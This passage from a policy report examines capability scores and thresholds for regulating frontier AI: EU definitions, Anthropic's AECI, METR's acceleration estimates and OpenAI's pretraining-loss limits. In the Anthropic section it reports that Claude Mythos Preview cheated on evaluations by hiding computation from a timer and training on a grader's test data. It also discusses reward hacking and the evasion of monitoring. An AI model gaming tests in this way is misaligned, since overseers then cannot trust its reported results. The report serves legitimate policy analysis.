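| Aspen | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.686 | 3 of 4 |
| Linden | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 4 of 4 |

With a cutoff of 0.75, Linden counts as general-purpose under every rule. Aspen counts if the law uses the arithmetic mean or requires good scores in three domains, but not if it uses either of the other means or requires good scores in all four.

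The rules also differ in how easily a developer could avoid them. If a model scores 0.8 in all four domains, lowering one score to 0.74 is enough to avoid a rule that requires every score to reach 0.75. To bring the arithmetic mean below 0.75, the developer would have to lower that score below 0.6.

Burden and colleagues tested these choices on 15 real models and found that the cutoff mattered much more than the type of mean. The models' abilities were fairly even across domains, so the three means usually differed by less than 0.1 on a scale where the best model scored about 5.

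| Cutoff | Models that count as general-purpose |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

These counts are the same for all three means. The researchers think a cutoff of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that would qualify. But GPT-4o's arithmetic mean in their results is 3.90, so it would narrowly fail, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would pass with 4.13. A definition of "general-purpose" that excludes GPT-4o would be hard to defend in court. The cutoff of 3.5 would include GPT-4o, but the researchers worry that low cutoffs include too many models.

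They also found that several models changed status when the required number of good domains rose or fell by one. They suggest requiring three good domains out of four as one option, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses. Penalising a serious weakness makes sense when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but often not when deciding whether it is dangerous, because a model skilled at hacking would still be dangerous if its reading comprehension were poor.

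### Adding safety tests and user numbers

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that combines a capability score with safety benchmarks instead of relying on the score alone. Safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack. All general-purpose models would take a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models with high scores, and any intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive safety tests.

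The proposal does not specify whether the stricter duties require both high capability and poor safety results, or only one of them. If both are required, a very capable model that behaves well in tests escapes those duties, even though someone might later remove its safeguards. Requiring both would also fit badly with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are enough. If either is sufficient, the safety tests can catch weaker models that behave dangerously, which was one of Vanschoren's main reasons for including them. But the cheap first stage would clear many of these models before they reached the full tests.

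Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control. For loss of control, the study lists METR's time horizon, which also measures capability, so the two triggers would partly measure the same thing for that risk.

The Joint Research Centre's study of user reach covers a risk that a capability score cannot measure. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias has little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions use it, even if it is far less capable than the most advanced models. The study's experts consider these harms less severe than a catastrophe but almost certainly already happening.

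One proposal would require every company offering access to a model, whether or not it developed the model, to report monthly user numbers once it passed a threshold, probably in the thousands of users. This would cover hundreds of companies. The authority would add up the reports for each model and treat reach as a relevant factor only when it was very large, for example in the millions. Surveys would not work because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

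However, the count can understate how many people a company's models reach. One business customer may serve a million people through its own app, which is why the experts want the app's operator to report as well. A company that often replaces its models could also spread its users over several versions, none of which reaches the threshold. If a popular but mediocre chatbot entered the systemic-risk category, most of the duties could apply to its biases too. The draft Code of Practice that the experts examined emphasised frontier dangers, but they found that only some of its duties, such as securing a model against theft, were mainly relevant to those dangers.

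### Proposals from outside the EU

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls on the US Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models. The center would consult industry, base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Maldonado argues that compute cutoffs will soon cover too many models while missing efficient ones.

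The proposal doesn't specify a test or score, so most of the difficult choices remain. Maldonado wants the definition to cover both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", but the most advanced models may not be the ones that pose the greatest risks. If open models two years behind the leaders can help someone make a biological weapon, a definition that moves with the frontier won't cover them.

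A proposal from Canada would regulate models according to how closely they resemble a human mind. It builds on *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI models on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people. A score of 100% means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that this score gives every ability the same 10% weight and tests each one only once. Reynolds would give reasoning 14% and processing speed 6%, for example, and add a stability score between 0 and 1. The stability score is the cube root of the product of three values: how well a model's pattern of strengths holds up when conditions change, how much new material it remembers after several days, and how well it corrects its own errors. The two scores together would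 determine a model's tier.

| Tier | Ability score | Stability | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85, with good memory after 72 hours | Independent safety audits and published results |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9, with each part above a human-based level | Restrictions on deployment, alignment tests and impact assessments |

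Reynolds presents the figures as templates. Requiring two scores and choosing some test conditions by lottery would make the system harder to game than a single cutoff. But a model's score would still depend on the weights. Reynolds' suggested weights give GPT-5 about 64% across its ten results, enough for Tier A, while equal weights give it 57%.

GPT-5 would probably fall outside the tiers anyway because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Even with perfect marks on the other two parts, a model must remember more than 42% of what it learned to get a stability score above 0.75. A model that forgets everything between sessions could therefore be an excellent hacker and stay outside every tier. Its users could make up for the forgetting by saving its notes in a file, which the memory test does not allow. This makes the tiers a poor way to identify dangerous models, though they may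 be a sensible way to decide whether a machine has general intelligence.

### A fixed cutoff or a moving one

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that defining frontier AI by comparison with the best models makes it a moving boundary. Using the ECI scores that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025, a law could set a fixed cutoff of 150 or cover every model within five points of the best. The second threshold would rise whenever a new model raised the top score.

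| Model | ECI | Fixed cutoff of 150 | Within 5 points of the best | Same rule after a new model scores 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the moving rule, a competitor's launch would immediately exempt three models from regulation, although they would be as dangerous as before. The fixed rule would keep covering Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, along with a growing number of newer models from smaller developers. The fixed cutoff is therefore better for preventing a particular kind of harm. The moving one makes more sense for duties to look for unknown risks, such as extensive testing of a model more capable than any before it.

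A moving cutoff also needs a rule on whether unreleased models count. If a developer's unreleased model counts as the best, its rivals may leave the category without knowing why. If only released models count, the cutoff will lag behind what the leading developers already have.

Rules based on a gap in points also assume that every point is worth the same. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this is not true of any existing measure of AI capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This proposal has the same problem, because somebody would have to define "much stronger".

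The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model uses time instead of a gap in points. As quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing*, it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Applying the definition requires only the models' ranking and their deployment dates. It also gives developers some certainty, because a covered model stays covered until a model at least as good has been in wide use for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that regulators could also cover specialised models with low general scores by adding separate thresholds for specific dangers, so that meeting any one of them would be enough for a model to be covered.

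Lawmakers could also use capability scores to adjust a compute threshold, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends. For example, a regulator could work out each year how much compute it takes to match GPT-5 and set the legal threshold at that amount. The law could still apply before anyone knew what a model could do, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses as an advantage of using compute. But an unusually efficient developer could stay below the threshold.

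Lawmakers who use a capability score must still choose between a fixed and a moving standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU's training-compute threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, because frontier training runs have grown. A compute threshold tied to GPT-5's capability would instead fall each year as training methods improved.

### Legal certainty and frequent updates

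American banking law uses a stable threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny. A bank can track its assets from month to month, in a unit that no publisher can redefine. If a law used a capability score that was updated every six months, a developer planning a year-long project would not know which tests its model would face at the end.

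The law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring each edition of the tests to be announced well in advance, and by applying the edition in force on a model's release date for as long as the model is on sale. Two equally capable models released a week apart might then be subject to different rules. That seems acceptable, since the alternative is either an outdated test or a legal status that can change twice a year. The law would still need an exception for models that gain important abilities after release, such as through new tools.

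### Who may change the index

If a statute referred to the current version of a private index, the company that publishes it could change who was regulated by changing the index's tests or their weights. That company is unelected, may sell services to the developers it ranks, and could stop publishing the index at any time. A developer that lost its exemption after a revision would have no obvious way to appeal.

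A public body is easier to hold to account, but it may be slow and short of technical staff. In the EU, the Commission could adopt the tests through delegated acts, but the European Parliament and national governments would need time to object to each one, which would make a six-month cycle difficult. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group could oversee how tests are selected, while the enforcement authority sets the reference model.

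Independent experts may be hard to find. The acknowledgements in Vanschoren's study list two people from Google DeepMind and one from MLCommons, which publishes a safety benchmark that the study describes. Such links are normal in so small a field and do not show bias, but members of an official group would need to declare them and stay out of decisions that affect their own tests or employers.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a useful safeguard in the ten-ability AGI score. Psychologists had already established the list of abilities, so nobody can narrow it after seeing a model's results without declaring a revision. The paper distinguishes this list from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight them and who certifies the results. A law could assign these tasks to different bodies, so that the people who write the questions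 do not also set the threshold.

The best arrangement would probably let private groups build and run the tests but give their results legal force only when a public authority adopts a specific version. The authority could let the groups make routine repairs on their own, but even repairs can change scores. One model's score rose by 2.7 points in August 2026 because Artificial Analysis changed its AI graders. The authority should therefore test every change on existing models before it takes effect, and require separate approval for any change that would move one of them across the threshold.

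## Scores that trigger action inside AI companies

A company can test a model long before anyone outside has access to it, and can act on the result without waiting for a law. Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, had the simplest rule for doing so. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of competitive programming problems, the company's policy called for evaluating it for dangerous capabilities.

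LiveCodeBench contains nothing about weapons, so a score of 50% is weak evidence of danger. A false alarm would only have meant that Magic ran some further tests, so the bigger worry is that the threshold could miss a dangerous model. A model that scored 45% on programming but had learned a great deal of biology would not have triggered those tests.

A threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench also becomes less useful over time, because once coding models commonly score that high, every new model passes. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, which slows this down but changes what a score of 50% means.

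### Anthropic's outgrown cutoffs

Anthropic has had the same trouble with a whole set of tests. Its safety policy includes a threshold for automated AI research, and the company asks, among other things, whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. To rule this out, it gave models research tasks with numerical cutoffs, each matched to a number of hours of skilled human work. One task is to speed up a language model's training, and a fourfold speed-up counts as four to eight hours of work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, gives average speed-ups of 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview.

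Recent models had passed nearly all the cutoffs, so passing no longer showed whether a model speeds up research dramatically. Anthropic still published the results but did not use them for its decision. It also had to discard some runs because Mythos Preview had cheated. In the training task, the model moved the computation where the timer did not count it. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them.

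### How the AECI works

Anthropic introduced the AECI with Mythos Preview, replacing a fixed cutoff with a trend. The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal data, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

To measure progress, Anthropic takes the score of each of its models at its best setting and keeps only those that set a new record. It fits a straight line to these scores over time, picks a point where the line may bend, and fits a second line after it. The slope ratio is the second line's slope divided by the first's. Through Opus 4.6, the line fitted to eight models rose by about 13.6 points a year.

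If AI models are doing useful research, each generation should help the next one arrive sooner, and capability scores should rise faster. But more chips, a larger model or one good idea from a human researcher would also have this effect, so the slope ratio can suggest that AI is speeding up AI research but not prove it.

Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, which equals five months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic calculated the ratio of the new slope to the old one with the bend placed at each of the three preceding models, and got values from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because the slope depends on how much time the jump is spread over. In a simplified version, where progress follows the old line exactly until the bend and then rises in a straight line to Mythos Preview's score, a later bend leaves less time for the same jump and so gives a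 steeper slope.

| Bend placed before Mythos Preview | Points a year after the bend | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |

Whether progress had doubled therefore depends on where someone puts the bend. The score was also uncertain. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's error bars were large because few tests were hard enough for it. The company considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

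Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about 1.0 points above the old trend line, or roughly four weeks ahead, which is within the error bars. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, quoted these figures from Anthropic and took them to suggest that Mythos Preview had not sped up the company's research much. This is fairly weak evidence, because Mythos Preview may have had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7 and the two belong to different model families.

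### What Anthropic decided, and on what grounds

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration. It gave four reasons.

The first piece of evidence was that staff who had made the main advances told interviewers that AI models had not significantly helped them. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive.

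Another reason was that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, with the help of earlier models, so it cannot measure what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This point is sound, but it also means the index registers an acceleration only after the next models have arrived, which makes it a poor early warning.

Anthropic also argued that faster staff do not mean equally faster progress. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and the fourfold gain would make progress about 1.3 times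 as fast. That result depends on the accuracy of the survey and of the assumed relationship.

Anthropic investigated several early claims that the model had made a major discovery by itself and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The main reason Anthropic gives for its final decision is that its staff used the model heavily every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. No number settled the matter, and the company describes the decision as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the safety policy. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in its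 conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

A bend in the AECI trend line can lead Anthropic to investigate and explain the change, but the system card sets no slope ratio at which a safeguard must take effect.

### What outsiders made of the bend

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* names an increase in training compute as another likely cause of the jump. It also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. Either explanation would fit a sudden jump better than a lasting acceleration.

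From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, with access to internal benchmarks, compute figures and employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the resulting estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
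|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

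METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if speed doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI was responsible for a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is close to the twofold acceleration Anthropic had ruled out in the spring, and the difference is well within the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

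Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The AECI is one of the few parts readers can see, so it probably matters more in public arguments than it did in METR's own thinking.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) read METR's trend since October 2025 as 29 points a year. After replotting METR's chart in several ways, dprkay found that a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well.

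nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast, while Anthropic's kept rising at the same rate. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing the research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

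If nostalgebraist is right, the bend reflects one company catching up on one technique, and it should not repeat. If AI is driving the research, the line should keep getting steeper. A few more model generations would help show which explanation is right, but by then it would be too late for the early warning to be much use.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an internal capability index. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the index had risen steadily and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

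Both companies had a model above the line, and both first attributed it to something other than AI research assistance. Their indices are not comparable because each company chooses its own tests, which could partly explain why one showed a steady line and the other a bend. Google DeepMind's explanation soon changed. The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

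### A waiting period for much stronger models

Private indices may soon matter outside the companies that keep them. In November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published proposals for AI legislation that include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

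Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in service, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing as a whole would provide an extra year or two.

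Suppose "much stronger" means a gain of five AECI points. If a company with a model at 160 then trains models that score 162, 164 and 166, none is five points above the one before it, so the company never has to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. If that was the model at 160, the company would have to wait when it reached 166.

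At 29 points a year, a company gains five points in about nine weeks, roughly the length of a 60-day wait, so Anthropic would start a new wait about as soon as the previous one ended. With a ten-point threshold, it would be waiting only half the time, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the number of days. A five-point gap is also smaller than the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded its trend, a measurement whose error bars Anthropic called quite large.

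The measurement would have to cover models that the public has never seen. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that charts Anthropic released in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, but no public leaderboard could have included it. Amodei's plan would also require evaluators inside the company, who could at least see the tests.

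### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure the same month. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

Loss has a precise definition. As a model reads a text it has not seen, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

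loss = average of −ln(p) over all tokens

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. Pachocki prefers to speak of log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss. OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. The loss figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the middle column converts them into the model's average probability for the right token (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

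| Loss | Probability of the right token | Associated model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Loss has some advantages as a measure. It does not saturate like an exam with a maximum score, and Lorica notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and they don't have to decide how to weight dozens of tests.

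*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki had already conceded. Losses are hard to compare between companies. They are not tied to tests that a company could use to decide what to do. They don't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low they can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

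The second problem seems particularly awkward for a safety limit, because a limit of 0.70 could come well before a dangerous ability appears or just after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### METR's reading of the OpenAI data

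In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, much as Anthropic does with the AECI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit and described what further data would help interpret the result.

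Loss improved faster than its earlier trend in 2026, but the capability indices, the ECI and METR's own MCI, did not break from theirs. METR returned to the discrepancy on 5 December, in a note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. Loss is measured without any such reasoning, so a large improvement in prediction need not bring an equally large one in test scores. METR calls this a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual research.

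In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research almost at once, around March 2026. gw does not claim to know this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.044 in the two years before the bend and 0.117 in the nine months after it, which is about seven times the earlier rate. Averaged over the whole period, the decline is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. The published losses support gw's account of the slow years, since GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 in 2023 and o3's was about 0.90 two years later. They do not explain why progress was so fast after the bend, and catching up should be temporary.

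The measurements may also have contributed. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter loss without any change in ability. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

### Kaplan's reply

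Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their values. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used to show what loss does not measure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
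|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on this capability index. A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the higher-scoring model.

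Kaplan first objects that loss cannot measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table is strong evidence for this, even though the capability scores come from Anthropic's own index. It is also weak evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation of the later bend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points higher than its predecessor with almost the same loss, so training after pretraining was already raising Anthropic's scores before late 2025, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

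The second objection is that a company could change the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be very capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would notice that at once, but a subtler change could distort the measurement almost as much. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If its developer trained it to give 2% of those tokens a probability of one in a million, the loss would rise to 0.96, close to GPT-3.5's level, while its predictions for the other 98% stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore want technical auditors who can inspect the training data and try to recover abilities that a company has hidden.

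The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating when the grader fails to notice. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time below the limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these unused improvements an overhang, because a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up very quickly.

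Pachocki had conceded most of the first objection and part of the second before Kaplan wrote, and had never proposed using loss alone. The two sides disagree most about the incentive argument. Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which would make a loss limit easy to get around. They still support one because a standard that slows part of the process can be extended later. This seems right if companies do extend it, but Kaplan's worry is the better prediction if they stop at pretraining.

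Kaplan proposes instead tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and sharing data with OpenAI and others. The last two measures are closer to what the limits are meant to prevent, but the dispute over the AECI's bend shows that the speedup is hard to estimate even with access to a company's records. Using several measures also requires a rule for when the measures give different results. With limits of 0.89 on loss and 145 on the AECI, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and o3 only the AECI limit. A rule triggered by either limit would have stopped both models, while one that required crossing both limits would have stopped neither.

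## How scores reach the public and shape views of risk

Companies decide whether to publish their internal scores, but METR's time-horizon chart has been freely available since March 2025. Many people who never read benchmark papers use it to judge how fast AI is advancing. Those who first see it in a news report or a social media post usually see only some of METR's caveats.

### From METR's chart to a forecast

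*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR's post about the result spread widely on social media. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique in Gary Marcus's newsletter, quotes one extrapolation that AI would do a reasonable job on "most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks" within 12 months. METR's chart could not support that prediction because METR had mostly tested software tasks with clear goals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

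In January 2026, one of the chart's main authors published a note on its limits (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The author was much more confident in the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, than in any model's exact position.

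In February, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The result reached a general audience through Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report. The reporter explained that the chart covers software tasks, that a model fails half of the tasks at its horizon, and that METR's staff were nervous about the measurement. But the report gave neither the 12-hour figure nor the interval, so readers could not tell whether the uncertainty was 10% or a factor of five. It also described a doubling of task length as AI "getting twice as good", which the chart does not measure.

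The report then overstated a different uncertainty by claiming that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". The wide interval applied to one model, while the trend is based on many models. Joel Becker of METR told the same reporter that progress appeared to be accelerating, and he had stopped paying into a pension because of it. Readers may well have remembered that detail longer than anything on the chart.

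Some later accounts got basic facts wrong. Newsroom America, summarising another outlet's coverage of METR's November update, gave the doubling time on the original chart as four months. A website summarising Computerworld's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* wrote that AI agents had cut the time for programming tasks from about 30 minutes to under 10. The International AI Safety Report, which the article covered, had found that agents could do harder tasks, not that they worked faster. They could now reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 minutes, up from under 10 a year earlier. The mistake may appear only in the summary.

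Forecasters have recorded how such measurements changed their views. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative, but warned against taking that figure literally. By November, METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours. METR had switched to new, harder tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast proved more accurate than Cotra had expected in March.

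A larger change came after METR estimated, also in November, that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The most bullish forecaster had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

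Lifland and colleagues reported METR's uncertainty and made their conclusion conditional on METR being right. Their central figure for the speed-up due to AI was 1.7-fold. This is roughly the overall speed-up of 2 raised to the power of 0.8, METR's guess at AI's share of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which would put the speed-up due to AI at 1.2 or 2.4. A forecast based on 1.2 would presumably have been much less dramatic.

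In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, which makes an informal judgment sound like a statistical result. Mowshowitz also attributed the doubling to progress on the ECI, although the figures came from Anthropic's internal AECI, so readers could easily have concluded that a public index had confirmed the acceleration.

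### How far behind is China?

In April 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence announced that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Its *AI Index Report 2026* cited the vote-based leaderboard LMArena, now called Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464, which the report described as a lead of 39 points, or 2.7%.

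The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6%. The leader's expected share of votes is more informative.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Anthropic's and DeepSeek's best models, March 2026 | 79 | 61% |
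| GPT-4 and the best Chinese model, May 2023 | More than 320 | More than 86% |

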